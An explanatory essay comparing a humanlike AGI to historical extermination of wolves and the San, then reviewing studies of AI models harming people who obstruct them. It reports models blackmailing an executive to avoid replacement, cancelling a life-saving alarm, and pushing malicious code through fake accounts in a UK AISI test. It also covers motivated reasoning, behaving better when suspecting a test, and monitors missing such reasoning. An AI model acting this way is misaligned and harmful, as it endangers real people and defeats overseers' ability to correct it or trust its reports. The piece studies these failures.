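Byrnes warns that an AGI would fall outside the human range even with carefully copied human instincts, because it would not grow up as people do. It would also think much faster and act in a world changing in ways nobody has experienced.

History is weak evidence about how a humanlike AGI would treat people, because its circumstances might differ from those of the people in the historical cases. The extermination of wolves does not show that an AGI would exterminate people. Montana's ranchers had debts and hard winters, and an AGI might have neither. It could also talk to the people in its way, whereas ranchers could not talk to wolves. The more encouraging cases are no more reliable. The people who brought wolves back to Yellowstone had grown up among other people, answered to voters and faced no threat from the wolves, and none of this might be true of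 an AGI.

Ninety years passed between Montana's first workable wolf bounty and the Endangered Species Act. Byrnes supposes that an AGI might think a hundred times faster than people, in which case it could do that much thinking in eleven months. It might come to protect people, as Americans came to protect wolves, before it had killed many of them, or it might finish the killing in the first week. Longer thought may not be what changed attitudes toward wolves, since they changed most among people who no longer lived with the animals.

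Byrnes describes a related dilemma about whether to fix an AGI's values. If programmers leave them open, they cannot predict what the AGI will want after years of new ideas and inventions. Fixing them rules out moral progress, and the fixed values may stop making sense as the world changes. An AGI whose values were fixed in 1915 would have kept exterminating wolves, while one whose values were left open might have come to protect wolves, or stopped caring about people. Byrnes leans towards leaving the values mostly open, as people's are, and trusting the AGI to preserve the ones it considers important.

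Seth Herd, another AI safety researcher, gives more weight to the society people live in. He co-wrote a fairly hopeful 2017 paper about using humans as a guide to brain-like AGI. In *Anthropomorphizing AI might be good, actually* (Herd, 2025), he rejects that paper's optimism, though he still thinks the comparison with humans helps people see that a capable agent with its own goals is dangerous. He believes people have elaborate inborn mechanisms that keep them cooperative, and that no AI yet built or designed has them. In a comment under the essay, he adds that an AGI probably won't get them because they are hard to reverse-engineer. Even if it did, he says, people are not reliably good outside the society that keeps them so, and an AGI would not live in that society.

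Herd was replying to a reader who blamed the genocide of Native Americans and the slave trade on false beliefs rather than a lack of compassion. He thinks atrocities need several causes at once. Some of the people who start them are psychopaths. Others adopt convenient beliefs, such as that the victims started it or are not really human, partly to keep thinking well of themselves. Ordinary people who know better go along because their families would suffer if they objected.

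The Cape frontier fits Herd's view better than the reader's. The governing council declared that the San were human, but the killing continued and declined only under the later British policies.

If behaviour depends this much on other people, an AGI's isolation could help or harm. It would have no neighbours to punish it for refusing to join a commando and no family to protect by keeping quiet, but it would also have no neighbours to feel ashamed in front of. Copies of the same AGI could watch one another, but they would probably share the same blind spots. The farmers who stopped killing San after 1798 had to live under the government that threatened them, whereas an AGI that no government could punish would have to restrain itself.

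## What present AI systems do when a person stands in the way

Nobody has built a brain-like AGI, so researchers cannot observe how one treats people who obstruct it. They can observe today's large language models, which learn to predict text from an enormous amount of human writing. Developers then train them further by rewarding the answers and finished tasks they want. These models have no inborn drives like those Byrnes hopes to copy, so researchers cannot learn from their behaviour whether such drives would work. But people do give them goals and let them act for hours without supervision, and sometimes a person stands in the way of a model's goal.

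### An executive who plans to replace the model

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran the best-known experiment. *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested 16 models from several developers, including Anthropic, in imaginary companies. Each model could read sensitive company information and send emails without asking anyone. The researchers gave the models only harmless goals, such as helping American industry to compete.

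In one scenario, a model read emails showing that an executive was about to shut it down and replace it, and that he was having an affair. He was an obstacle in the same sense as the shepherd's wolf, since the model would have been better off if he had left the company. Nobody suggested blackmail, but Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each threatened to expose the affair in 96 per cent of runs. Three other companies' models did so in about 80 per cent.

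The researchers also tested the threat of replacement and the conflict of goals separately. Some models did harm when they faced replacement but their goal was not at stake. Some also did harm when the company had changed direction but did not plan to replace them, and in one such case, models leaked confidential designs to a competitor. The models did not seek out people to harm when there was neither a threat nor a conflict, but either one was enough to change what some of them did.

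Telling the models not to endanger anyone or use people's private affairs as leverage reduced the blackmail but did not stop it. Some models wrote in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical and then did it anyway.

In a more extreme version, the executive was trapped in a server room with too little oxygen, and an automatic alarm had called for help. The model could cancel the alarm, but its instructions said to do so only for false alarms. Most of the models cancelled it in at least some runs, leaving him to die. This is the nearest thing to evidence about killing, but it is weak because the researchers designed the scenario so that a single message would remove him.

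The other scenarios were contrived too. There were few emails, and the affair stood out like a clue in a detective story, so a model trained on fiction might just have been continuing the plot. The researchers also removed most of the harmless options. An AGI dealing with the residents of the valley could have paid them or built a longer power line, but these models could do little except cause harm or fail. We therefore cannot infer from the rates how often a model would harm somebody in ordinary work, and Anthropic said at the time that it knew of no such case in real use.

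To address the suspicion that the models thought the scenario was fictional, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55 per cent of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in under 7 per cent of those in which it concluded that it was being tested. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that it did harm only because it thought the people were fictional.

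Later models did better, but the improvement is hard to interpret. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 hardly ever misbehaved in these scenarios, though it often wrote that it seemed to be in a test. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with this suspicion, it misbehaved somewhat more.

### A programmer who would not approve the code

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, sets new models hacking exercises to find out how dangerous they could be. In one exercise in July 2026, a model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left the models connected to the internet and switched off the safeguards that normally limit their use in cyberattacks. Cyber Daily reports that the exercise had also been set up wrongly, with no apparent solution, which pushed the models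 towards more drastic methods. The institute had not told the models to leave outsiders alone, because it had not realised that models trained to behave well would need to be told.

On 28 July, UK AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving the system. UK AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of the exercise. In ten of them, a model acted against real people or organisations outside the exercise. Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions. These occurred in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

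In the most serious run, Mythos 5 could not get into the network, so it turned to a real software project unrelated to the exercise. It submitted a malicious change to the project's code and created fake accounts to press the maintainer, the person who decides which changes to accept, into approving it. Constantin's *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (2026) reports that when the maintainer warned the model, it replied that the warning was unfair. The maintainer never accepted the code, and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that nobody was harmed.

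The maintainer resembled the beaver more than the wolf. Mythos 5 had no reason to get rid of him, because its route into the network depended on him approving the code. He was an obstacle only because he used his own judgement, and the model tried to get past that by deceiving him.

This case answers part of the objection to the 2025 study, because nobody planned the situation and the victim was real. But it shares one weakness with that study, because the model had no legitimate way to succeed in either, though only the study arranged this on purpose.

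### Telling the model that the person is real

Mythos 5 called the people it was attacking "personas" and treated them as part of the exercise. If it sincerely believed they were, the incident was a factual mistake. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this for the institute in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the run with different information.

A model working on a long task fills up its memory, so it periodically receives a summary of its work and continues from there. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They removed wording that described real people as simulated, then added up to 16 hints or explicit statements that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. Another program, with no internet access, simulated the outside world.

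The researchers ran the replay 25 times at each of nine levels of information. Mythos 5 continued the attack, or prepared a further one, just as often no matter how much it had been told, and with all 16 statements it did so every time. But when the researchers stopped to ask it directly, about four statements were enough for it to answer, more often than not, that the attack was out of bounds and would harm a real person.

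An explicit order had much more effect, though Mythos 5 still attacked in three of the 25 runs (12 per cent) when the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK". The order might have more effect if it came from the user or the developer, as it normally would, instead of appearing in a summary.

The information that a real person would be hurt had no effect, but a prohibition stopped most of the attacks. Cape farmers also responded more to the threat of prosecution than to being told that the San were human.

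Most of the other models were inconsistent too. Of the seven the researchers compared, six frequently continued the attack in circumstances where, if asked, they said it would harm real people. The exception, Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack. The inconsistency between what models said and did depended partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, it was clear in just three models, all from Anthropic. Models that gave up usually did not undo what they had already done to the maintainer.

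#### Convenient reasons

Järviniemi and colleagues found that, depending on the model, between 11 and 57 per cent of the runs that ended in an attack contained some explicit thought about real-world harm. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, it often gave bad reasons for saying no. In 90 per cent of its answers it pointed out that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers now have such files. In 17 per cent it argued that a proper exercise would never let it attack an outsider, so the maintainer could not be an outsider. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that during the incident itself the model had reasoned that the website was probably real, but still assumed the developers were part of the exercise.

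The researchers call this *motivated reasoning*. They found 15 kinds of invalid argument, all favouring the conclusion that let the model continue. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the maintainer was real, so invalid arguments would mostly conclude that the maintainer was simulated anyway. Better evidence is that Mythos 5 gave more of these arguments than less capable Anthropic models did, so its errors weren't simply due to a lack of ability. It also became more likely to call the maintainer simulated as it got further into the task, although it had learned nothing to justify this.

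Farmers at the Cape also persuaded themselves that the San who stood in their way were not quite people. The farmers were wrong, but a language model that says the people in a hacking exercise are simulated is often right, because they usually are.

Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training is the cause. Rewarding models for finishing tasks may favour those that believe whatever lets them finish, whether or not it's true. The researchers don't have enough information about Anthropic's training to check this. Anthropic had found much the same pattern in September, when it investigated separate incidents during its own tests. It described biased reasoning about whether the internet was real, and a reckless willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task.

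A model that reasons that nobody real is involved is also harder to supervise, because a program that checks its reasoning for bad intentions may find only that sincere-sounding explanation. Anthropic's own monitor would probably have missed one of the company's incidents for this reason. Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that the common factor in the companies' and the institute's incidents was that nobody was monitoring the tests.

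### Whether newer models are safer

To find out whether the incident was a one-off, Järviniemi and colleagues wrote 100 simulated hacking exercises. Each began with a message describing failed attempts and included outsiders whom the model could attack although they were not part of the task. The table shows how often eight models tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason they gave in the runs where they did not.

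| Model | Developer | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 200 | 8% | Practical difficulty |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 60% | Practical difficulty |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 1% | Forbidden or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 300 | 0.3% | Forbidden or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 300 | 0% | Forbidden or harmful |
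| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 500 | 0% | Practical difficulty |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 500 | 7% | Forbidden or harmful |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 300 | 32% | Forbidden or harmful |

The last three Anthropic models, which are newer than Mythos 5, attacked far less often than it did. OpenAI's models attacked more often with each generation.

GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack, mostly because it ran into difficulties or expected to. A more capable model with the same attitude would have fewer difficulties, which may be part of why the rate rose in its successors. Wolves in rough country similarly survived because they were hard to reach, until people found an easier way to reach them.

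The figures for GPT-6 Astra are hard to interpret. In 89 per cent of its runs, it correctly stated that the responses it was getting were fabricated, so it may not have thought it was attacking anyone, but it was still exceeding the limits of its task.

The newer Anthropic models may have behaved better because they suspected that they were being tested. They suspected this much more often than Mythos 5, which raised the possibility in only 2 per cent of its runs, and it gave them a reason to behave well that they would not have outside a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the change. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot separate the two. Some of the improvement is probably real, since these models mainly explained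 their restraint by saying that the attack was forbidden or harmful. But they might say the same in a test even if they would attack elsewhere, much as a calculating AGI would pay the residents of the valley for as long as somebody could shut it down.

### Motives

None of this behaviour requires anything like anger. Mythos 5 pursued the maintainer because it had a task to finish, and the blackmailing models were protecting a goal or a position. They were closer to the indifferent AGI that compares the drawbacks of its options than to a farmer who has come to hate his neighbours. Blackmail and false identities are human methods, but a system that has read millions of accounts of them could use them without sharing the feelings of the people who used them before.

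The models also failed to think about their victims, as people often do. On Byrnes's theory, people look away partly because a friend's suffering hurts them. A language model may feel no such pain, and rewards for finishing tasks would be enough to produce the same neglect. So the resemblance doesn't show that these models have working human compassion that failed under pressure, which is the possibility the argument from pests is about.

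None of the tests offered the choice that ranchers now face between killing the animals and paying more to live alongside them. The 2025 scenarios made harm nearly the only way to succeed, and the maintainer was more useful to Mythos 5 alive. An experiment closer to the history would give a model several workable ways to get past a person, at different prices, and record how much more it would spend to avoid hurting them.
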